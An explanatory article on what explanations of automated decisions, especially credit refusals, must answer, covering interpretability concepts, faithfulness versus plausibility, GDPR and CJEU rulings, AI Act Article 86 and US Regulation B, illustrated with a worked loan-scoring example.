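# What an explanation of an automated decision must answer, and how to test whether it does

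## What an explanation of an automated decision is

Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then signs. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision rule from records of past cases instead of a person writing it. An explanation of such a decision is information given to a person about why the system produced its output or how it behaves in general. The research field that tries to supply this information is called explainable AI, or XAI.

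The field has not agreed on its basic terms. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of only 25, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is too wide for such errors to explain.

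### A trained model and its decision

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. In lending, the examples are old loans. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on 26,064 applications, each with eleven facts about the borrower and the loan, plus whether the borrower repaid. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model turns the facts about a new applicant into a number. To turn that number into a decision, somebody has to choose a cut-off (Pratama and Tseng's was a predicted default probability of 0.362), and the lender refuses the applicants on the wrong side of it.

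An invented loan model, small enough to work through by hand, shows the parts:

score = 10 × monthly income − 5 × debt − 8 × late payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves a loan at a score of 20 or more. One applicant earns €3,000 a month, owes €2,000 and has paid late once. The applicant's score is 30 − 10 − 8 = 12, so the lender refuses the loan.

Suppose the applicant asks why. Ordinary speech does not distinguish between the thing to explain (the score of 12 and the refusal), the method that produces an answer (here some arithmetic, in a real system usually a separate program) and the information that reaches the applicant, perhaps as a letter. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio and colleagues, 2021) calls these the explanandum, the explanation and the explanans. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) adopted these names for its review of ways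 to evaluate explanations. Outside such reviews, "explanation" commonly means the information itself, as it does in the definition above.

The separation is useful when an answer looks odd. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a photograph "bird" and provides a heatmap of the image regions said to have determined the label. If the heatmap highlights the wrong part of the picture, the viewer cannot tell whether the classifier relied on that part or whether the classifier is sound and the method that drew the heatmap is faulty. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more trustworthy, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty classifier.

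### Interpretability, and an objection to the word

Interpretability is a property of the system, not of the letter. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the reader, since terms that a statistician understands may mean nothing to a borrower. The definition does not include a way to measure understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed instead evaluating interpretability with experts, with lay people or without people.

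A year earlier, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had objected that "interpretability" does not name a single property. Some people who call a model interpretable mean that a person can calculate the output from the inputs and parameters, working through every step, in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability, and the loan model has it because the calculation took only one line.

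Others mean decomposability, where each input, parameter and step has its own meaning. The loan model seems to have this too, since 8 is the penalty for a late payment. Lipton warns against taking such readings at face value, because a weight depends on what else is in the model. In a model of flu risk, vaccination can have a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If the lender retrained the loan model with length of employment as an extra input, the 5 in front of debt might well change, even though nothing about debt had changed.

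Another meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the loan model does, training can be proved to reach a unique solution. Lipton noted that deep neural networks had no such guarantee. Other people want useful information about a model's behaviour after the fact, regardless of how it works inside, which Lipton calls post-hoc interpretability. He points out that people are interpretable only in this sense, since we give reasons for our decisions without being able to report how our brains reached them.

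A model can have one of these properties without another. A weighted sum of ten thousand inputs is algorithmically transparent, but nobody can work through it, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through than an unwieldy list of rules. The familiar claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore true in one sense and doubtful in another, and Lipton asks anyone who makes such a claim to say first which sense they mean. The same objection applies to Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition, which is broad enough to cover most of what Lipton lists. It works as a statement of the aim, but it cannot settle a dispute between two people who mean different things by interpretability.

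Usage has not converged since. *GFGE* (2026) identifies three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. The first is that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it. The second reverses this, holding that every explainable model is interpretable but not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) takes the second position and also requires explainable systems to be able to defend their actions and withstand an audit. The third treats the two words as synonyms. A reader therefore learns very little from "the system must be interpretable" in a contract or specification unless the writer states what would count as interpretable.

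### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation for the system's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of explaining why a lender rejected a particular loan application, which is local, and which features govern how galaxies form, which is global. They suggest that people want local explanations to justify a specific decision, and global ones for scientific understanding or detecting bias.

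For the loan model, the global explanation is the formula. The local explanation of the refusal is that income added 30 points, debt took away 10 and the late payment took away 8, which left the applicant 8 points short. This local explanation carries over to other applicants only because the model is a weighted sum, so a late payment takes 8 points off anyone's score.

In more complicated models, the effect of an input can depend on how far it changes and on the values of the other inputs. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) illustrate this in *Explaining Explanations in AI* with an example from Miller's work. Somebody believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings will hardly weaken the belief, since insects can lose wings, but learning that it has two may persuade the person that it is a fly. An explanation based only on the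 small change would give wings almost no importance, which is correct for that change but wrong for the larger one. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that a simplified local account is useful to people who know where it stops being accurate, but can mislead those who do not. Refused borrowers usually do not know. If a lender with a complex model tells a borrower that one late payment lowered their score by 8 points, the borrower cannot safely assume that a second would lower it by 8 more.

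### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

There are two ways to explain a decision to the applicant. The first is to use a model that people can read, which Moshkovitz and colleagues call a glass-box model. Its designers spell out the decision logic and keep it small enough for humans to handle. The second is to take whatever model predicts well and apply a separate method to it afterwards, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc methods include attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output; counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have had to differ for the output to change; and surrogates, which are simple models built to imitate the complex one.

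Post-hoc methods exist because a typical real model is far too large to read the way one reads the loan formula. Pratama and Tseng's credit model contains four groups of decision trees, 1,650 trees in all, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions up to eight deep. It also contains a neural network, and a second, smaller network combines the results from the four groups and the first network into one probability. Image models are larger still. Gilpin and colleagues cite one, popular in 2018, with about 50 million parameters and ten billion arithmetic operations for every picture. If a lender printed out every parameter and operation in its model, Gilpin and colleagues would call that a perfectly complete explanation, but no applicant could use it.

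Size is partly a choice, though, and at least one important credit score now uses fewer criteria than it once did. SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose reports Germans need for loans and rental contracts, now computes its score by adding up points for twelve criteria, which gives a total between 100 and 999. The earlier method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported at the launch in March 2026 that consumers would be able to calculate the new score themselves.

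People may still have questions about a score even when they can read its formula. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a consumer whose rating fell to "good" under the new method although, as far as the consumer could see, their finances had not got worse. The consumer found the drop neither transparent nor justified. A table of points shows how the new total is calculated but cannot show why it differs from last year's. The table also does not cover the whole loan decision, since banks combine the SCHUFA score with other data.

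*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. It cites attention mechanisms, components of language-processing networks that assign weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the output, until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reached it. The loan model's interpretability is easy to verify because anyone can redo the sum.

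### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with distinguishing two ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Some authors, including Dembinsky and colleagues, call this fidelity. Plausibility is how well the explanation convinces people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if the lender wrote to the applicant that a short time in their present job had counted against the application, most people would accept the reason, but it would be false because the loan model has no input for employment.

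Experiments with more realistic models have produced letters of this kind. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on 800 German loan applications from the 1970s, ran it on 200 others, and selected 100 applicants it classed as bad risks. For each applicant they computed SHAP values, a widely used form of attribution. They then gave five language models the applicant's details and the three inputs with the largest values, and told them to explain the refusal in plain language.

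Three entries in the data sound bad but had pushed towards approval: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and a credit history marked "critical". GPT-4o mini's explanations never gave the right direction for these entries, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did in 80 to 94% of cases. An applicant who reads that a critical credit history contributed to the refusal has no reason to doubt it, and may spend a year trying to repair something that had helped their application.

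Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. They repeated the exercise with data on employees, school pupils and law students. Across all four datasets, 86% of the errors about direction presented a favourable fact as a reason for the unfavourable decision, which is the kind of reason a reader of a refusal expects to find. The smaller language models misdescribed 51 to 59% of the favourable facts in this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed only 3%. The study judged the explanations against SHAP values, which are themselves a post-hoc account of the credit model, so strictly it shows that the explanations contradicted the attribution they were supposed to put into words.

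Pratama and Tseng found the same fault in their own system, where a small language model received four factors and reversed the direction of three. This evidence carries less weight because it comes from a single audited case. They observe that a wrong rationale is more dangerous when it is fluent, because it is more persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on the explanation. The judge cannot detect the mismatch by reading more carefully, because that would require already knowing how the model worked, and a judge who knew that would not need the explanation.

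An explanation can also be faithful to the attribution and still sound absurd, as in "Your critical credit history counted in your favour." A smoother letter would have hidden the absurdity, but seeing it lets the lender ask whether the old records contain some quirk that the model has picked up.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable in practice. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. A letter that mentions only the late payment is correct about part of the loan model's decision, because without that payment the score would have been exactly 20. But it omits the debt, which lowered the score more. The letter is enough for an applicant who suspects that the bank has someone else's late payment on file, but it would mislead one who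 wants to know what counted most against the loan.

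## Deciding when an explanation is owed and what the law asks of it

Most automated decisions come without an explanation, and few people want one. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of postal code sorting, aircraft collision avoidance and ad servers, which all compute their output without human intervention. They say a system can go unexplained if a bad result has no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is not perfect.

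Judgments about a decision's consequences can become outdated, as in the ad server example. EU law now classes AI systems used to target job advertisements as high-risk. Someone who never sees the advertisement will not know there was a decision to ask about.

### Incompletely specified problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an explanation is necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. A machine learning system optimises what its designers wrote down. If they could not write down part of what they wanted, nobody can train the system to achieve that part or test whether it does.

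Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty because it produces a bias that nobody has quantified. Engineers can put a number on the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and reason with it, and the same is true of uncertainty from a small dataset or a limited sensor. In the invented loan model, suppose that 30 in every 100 past borrowers with a score of 12 failed to repay. The lender does not know whether this applicant would have repaid, but it knows the odds. But the formula also treats all late payments alike, so it deducts 8 points even for a payment that went late during a hospital stay, and the lender cannot learn from more repayment records whether that is what it wanted.

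Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios, including scientific understanding, safety and ethics. Scientists want knowledge, but nobody can fully define it for a computer to optimise, so they ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. Complex systems can't be fully tested for safety because nobody can list every situation in which they might fail. In ethics, a lender may want a "fair" classifier of loan applications, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode in full. Even if the lender builds in protection for particular groups, it can overlook a bias it never considered. Engineers, for example, unintentionally built gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and noticed it only afterwards.

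The remaining scenarios concern goals. A system may pursue a stand-in for the real objective. For example, a clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may also compete, so that people have to balance them case by case. This last scenario stretches the word "incomplete", because each goal may be well defined even though the designers have not specified how much of one they would give up for the other.

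Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness helps a designer see where an explanation might expose a problem, but it does not establish who may demand one. Hardly any real task is completely specified, so incompleteness alone would justify asking for an explanation of nearly everything. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe explanation as only one way of making gaps in a specification visible.

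### When one person owes another an explanation

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, asked when people already expect one another to explain a decision. They noted that explaining takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. New doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior ones, while experienced doctors do not.

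The group found three conditions for an obligation to explain. First, the decision must have affected someone other than the person who made it. Investors may owe an account of their strategy if they lose a client's money, but not if they lose only their own. Second, knowing about an error must be useful, for instance because the injured person could get compensation or later decisions would improve. A casino is not owed an explanation of a winning roulette player's bets, since it cannot recover the money and the situation will not recur. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error.

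A decision's inputs may raise suspicion, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender refuses a loan without checking the credit report. Its outcome may also raise suspicion, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers or a self-driving car veers off an empty road. The setting alone may be enough. Company directors can enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, so people may want a board to explain even decisions that look proper.

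These considerations have to be weighed against one another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that less evidence of a mistake is needed to demand an explanation when the injury is serious and has an obvious remedy, and that strong suspicion of a mistake can justify demanding one for a fairly minor harm.

The refused loan applicant has plainly been affected, and knowing about an error would allow them to correct the file or apply again. But they may have no grounds to suspect an error until the lender explains, because the word "refused" does not show which inputs the lender used or how similar applicants fared. In US civil cases, the complaining party must generally allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to account for itself. The data protection and credit laws described below do not require this of applicants, which seems the better rule for decisions that people cannot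 observe.

People and machines also differ in when they must prepare to explain a decision. A doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis when a patient sues, but an AI system that deletes its inputs to save space or protect privacy cannot, so its designers have to decide before anyone complains whether to keep the records an explanation would need. For now, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to the standard the law already applies to people. Firms could then not escape that standard by using an AI system, and developers would not have to provide explanations that the law could not require of a person. The explanation should show whether and how particular inputs affected the outcome, which the group divides into three questions.

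### Statistics and proofs

Explanation is one way to hold a decision-maker to account, and the same group compares it with statistical evidence and formal guarantees.

Statistical evidence of overall performance could justify using a system without an explanation of any single decision, for example if an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots or a diagnostic tool reduces mortality. Such evidence can also reveal wrongs that no single case would show, such as a lender approving more men than women when other factors are equal. It suits problems where people can fully state what counts as a good outcome and can tolerate some bad outcomes while the evidence accumulates, but it cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case.

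A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has some property. People trust encryption because of such proofs, and they can accept a lottery as fair because it follows a set procedure, even though nobody can fully explain how the computer generated the winning numbers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call guarantees the gold standard when both the problem and the solution can be written out formally, but they think this is rare.

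All three are available for the loan model. The lender can prove that paying off debt never lowers a score, because the formula subtracts 5 points for every thousand euros owed. It can publish how often borrowers at each score fail to repay. The late payment on this applicant's file belongs to someone with the same name. Neither the proof nor the repayment figures would reveal that error, but an explanation that mentions the payment would let the applicant notice it.

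The methods can also be used together. In US cases about jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain.

### The objection that reliability comes first

Some writers on medicine think the demand for explanation is largely misplaced. Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long relied on treatments nobody understood, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone discovered how it worked. Trials have also shown treatments with a convincing theory behind them to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability should take priority over explaining how it reaches its results.

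Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also argue, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, that a heatmap over a chest X-ray may show which area influenced a diagnosis, but not what in that area mattered or whether it was medically sensible. Doctors then fill in the missing part with what they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommends validating the system thoroughly and reserving explanation methods for developers and auditors studying a model's general behaviour, rather than using them to reassure a doctor about one patient.

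Doshi-Velez and Kim had already conceded part of this when they exempted well-validated systems from the need for explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues further concede that requiring explanations may lead designers to reject a more accurate system because nobody can reduce it to factors a person understands. Staff may likewise pass over the best option for one that is easier to defend in court. The researchers suggest that if the unexplained version makes fewer mistakes, it may be better to use it and monitor whether its errors fall on protected groups.

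The main reply is that a reliability test measures only the outcome somebody chose. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned from hospital records that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients had done well because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them intensive care. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. The researchers found the problem because one of their models consisted of rules they could read. London could answer, correctly, that a trial of the system in actual use would also have exposed the problem, but the trial would have put its patients at risk.

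Another reply is that a lender and a refused applicant want different things, whereas a doctor and patient both want the diagnosis to be right. A model can predict defaults very well while using a characteristic that the law forbids. An applicant contesting a refusal also gains little from hearing that the model is right 95 times in 100, because the dispute is about whether this case is one of the other five.

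The objection is therefore a good reason not to offer an explanation in place of validation, especially in clinical settings where researchers can measure the outcome that matters. It is much weaker when people want reasons so that they can dispute a decision about themselves. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would not require a toaster to explain itself, but they would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if that made it possible to check that it does not discriminate. The criticism of heatmaps still applies to such a loan system, because an applicant cannot contest a decision with an explanation that misdescribes it. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations improve decisions.

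### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 15, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

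Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote that the GDPR required explanation only in very limited contexts. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since strengthened the applicant's position. The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the ruling as saying that a bureau's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This applies even when the lender takes the final step.

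The other ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

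An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the agency should disclose the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the answer.

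The CJEU did not adopt the list, but it held that the customer has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula alone is not concise and intelligible enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. For a credit profile, the judges said, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the lender might write that it used income, debt and late payments, and that the applicant would have been approved without the late payment or with an income of €3,800.

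The judgment also limits what companies can withhold as trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes the explanation contains secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see.

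Under the ruling, an explanation must enable the person to express their point of view and contest the decision. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so the judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the real profile differed from the one it had sent. But they did not say how accurate a simplified explanation must be or how to establish that an ordinary person understands it. The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the CJEU did not require this. A false but plausible explanation may go unnoticed unless an authority or court compares it with the system.

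The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword the GDPR's article on automated decisions, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Only the part about the AI Act has become law, so the GDPR wording that the CJEU interpreted still applies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German IT security company usd, forecasts agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

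### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own right to explanation in Article 86. People can invoke it against the deployer (the organisation using the system) when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, lists credit scoring, recruitment, exam grading, public benefits, health and life insurance and emergency triage among the uses covered. Fraud detection is an exception.

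According to the English text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". This covers more than the model, so a bank would have to say whether the score alone decided the loan or a loan officer weighed it against other factors, and what those factors were.

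Article 86 can also apply where a human made the decision. The accompanying recital refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article itself as covering any use of the system that could substantially influence the result. They argue that under a narrower reading, the article would add nothing to the GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling. This overlap matters because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. According to an analysis published by the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably remain secondary to the GDPR.

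Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the amendment, agreed with commentators who thought the article belonged with the other duties of deployers, in one of the sections later postponed.

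Even so, Article 86 may be of little use to a borrower at present. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. The European Parliament and Council also kept a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules begin to apply. The Act will bind operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. On the most natural reading, the grace period covers every credit-scoring system now in use. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

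Article 86 requires an explanation to be "clear and meaningful" but sets no further test of adequacy. Its recital says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC's position paper, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), also argues that people must be able to challenge the decision effectively. Technical standards have not filled the gap. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

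### US credit law

Lenders in the United States had to explain credit refusals before they used machine learning, and the duty applies whether a person or a computer decides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. The lender must either include the statement with the refusal or tell the applicant how to request it. The statement must give the principal reasons, and failure to reach a qualifying score does not count as one, so a letter that gives only "your score was 12 and we require 20" would break the rule.

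The official commentary on Regulation B, as it stood at the end of 2025, is more detailed than either European law. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. The refusal letters in Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment that blamed a favourable fact would therefore fail. However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so giving "length of residence" as a reason is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

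The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the regulation dealt with discrimination rules and would not change the requirement to state reasons.

The commentary also comes closest to a test of adequacy, because it describes acceptable ways of selecting the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results to either. With invented averages, the comparison for the loan model looks like this:

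| Points from | Income | Debt | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 30 | −10 | −8 | 12 |
| Average applicant who just passed | 33 | −5 | −8 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | −12 | −2 | 18 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant lost 5 points on debt, 3 on income and none on late payments, so the lender would list debt first and leave out the late payment. If the lender uses the average for all applicants instead, the applicant lost 6 points on late payments and 2 on income, and did better than average on debt. The commentary permits both methods, so the lender could lawfully give either set of reasons for the same refusal.

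## Writing down the questions the explanation must answer

The two lists of reasons differ because one explains why the applicant did worse than people who narrowly passed, and the other explains why the applicant did worse than applicants in general. A lender that has not decided which question it is answering may send reasons that are correct but don't answer what was asked.

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

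- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

### The answers for the loan applicant

A list of main factors needs somebody to compare the applicant with. Suppose the most common kind of applicant at this lender earns €4,000 a month, owes €1,000 and has never paid late. This typical applicant scores 35, well above both of the averages used earlier, and the refused applicant is 23 points behind:

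| Points from | Income | Debt | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 40 | −5 | 0 | 35 |
| Refused applicant | 30 | −10 | −8 | 12 |
| Difference | −10 | −5 | −8 | −23 |

Income counted most against the applicant, followed by the late payment and then debt. Income did not come first under either of the averages that the US commentary allows, so a list of factors means little unless the reader knows which comparison produced it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think such lists are useful where society has already decided which factors must or must not count. For example, a court should consider the child's interests in a custody case and should ignore race in a criminal prosecution.

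Whether changing a factor would have changed the decision is a separate question. With everything else unchanged, the applicant would have reached 20 points with an income of €3,800, with a debt of €400, or without the late payment. Income was the largest factor, but changing either of the others could also have reversed the refusal. Cutting the debt to the typical applicant's €1,000 would not have been enough, because it would have raised the score only to 17.

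In some cases, changing the largest factor cannot reverse the decision. An applicant who earns €1,900, owes €6,000 and has never paid late scores −11. Compared with the typical applicant, this applicant lost 25 points on debt and 21 on income, but clearing the whole debt would raise the score only to 19. A letter giving debt as the main reason would be accurate, but the applicant could repay the €6,000 because of it and be refused again.

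According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, asking whether changing a factor would have changed the decision is most helpful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. Race was an example in US college admissions when they wrote. An investigator can change only that input and compare the effect with what a proper use would produce.

Answering the question about similar cases requires comparing our applicant with another. Someone with the same income and debt but no late payment scores 20 and gets the loan, so the late payment explains the difference. Someone who earns €5,000, owes €6,000 and has paid late once has quite different finances from our applicant but also scores 12, because the extra income adds 20 points and the extra debt takes 20 away.

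With this formula, the comparison with the twin repeats the calculation for removing the late payment. At a real bank the two can give different results, since the twin's application may have gone through an earlier version of the model or reached a more lenient loan officer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the question asked to check consistency. A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but people might object if it relied on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases. The loan formula gives everyone 10 points per thousand euros of income, but nobody can find such a guarantee by reading through a model with 1,650 trees.

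A financial institution has used nearly the same list. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes how its data science team approached IBM, which had released a free toolkit of explanation methods. For each of its models, the team wanted to know which features mattered most in general, which ones drove a given decision, what minimal change would alter it, and whether similar inputs produced the same result. This is weak evidence that people ask these questions unprompted, because Arya and colleagues learned that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions.

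### The comparison behind a why-question

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and he calls the alternative the foil.

People often leave the foil unstated, and an answer that suits one foil can fail for another. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the example of Mr Jones, who opened the window "because he was hot". This doesn't help someone wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, because being hot is a reason to do either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) has a similar case in which Elmo drinks water. His thirst explains why he drank something, but only his hatred of tea explains why he chose water over tea.

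The refused applicant could have several people in mind when asking "Why was I refused?":

| The applicant's comparison | Score | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same applicant last year, with the same income and debt but no late payment | 20 | The late payment |
| A colleague with the same debt and one late payment, who earns €4,000 | 22 | Income |
| A sister with the same income and one late payment, who owes €400 | 20 | Debt |

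Any of the three inputs can therefore be the right answer to identically worded questions, and each answer is complete even though it leaves out the other two inputs. *Explainable AI* credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with observing that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause of the event.

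Some foils are outcomes the model cannot produce. If the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one, the answer is in the bank's lending policy. Analyzing the formula won't help, because the formula has no input for the size of the loan and leads to only two outcomes.

A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two named outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation explores how small changes to the input could lead to a different outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) observes that people often conflate the two. The difference is less clear when there are only two outcomes, as with the loan. But if the lender could also refer an application to a loan officer, the smallest change that altered the outcome of a referred application might lead to a refusal, which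 would not help an applicant who asked why they were not approved.

Philosophers disagree about whether causal explanations must be contrastive. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that they must, and thinks traditional theories of explanation could account for them even if they were. Someone drafting a refusal letter doesn't have to settle this dispute. They only need to know that the right answer changes with the foil, as the loan example shows.

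Miller draws other lessons about how to word an answer. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and are somewhat biased in choosing them. They also find statistics unsatisfying as an explanation unless a cause is given too, so most people who ask why they were refused a loan would not be satisfied with the default rate among past borrowers with the same score. Explanations are also social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

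Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller argues, partly by analogy, that it also applies to machines. Some work supports the analogy, suggesting that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. The questions that users of such systems ask are a useful check on his argument.

### Collecting the questions that users ask

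Researchers in human–computer interaction started writing down these questions before the current interest in machine learning. They were studying context-aware applications, programs that respond to sensor readings about a user's surroundings. Early applications that gave explanations covered only a few questions, mainly what the program had done, what inputs it had used, why it had acted and why it had not done something else.

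Brian Lim and Anind Dey showed people scenarios involving such applications and found that they asked a wider range of questions. Lim and Dey sorted the questions into types, including inputs, outputs, how, why, why not, what if, what else, the system's certainty, and the user's control over the system. By 2011 they had built a toolkit that generated explanations for eight types of question.

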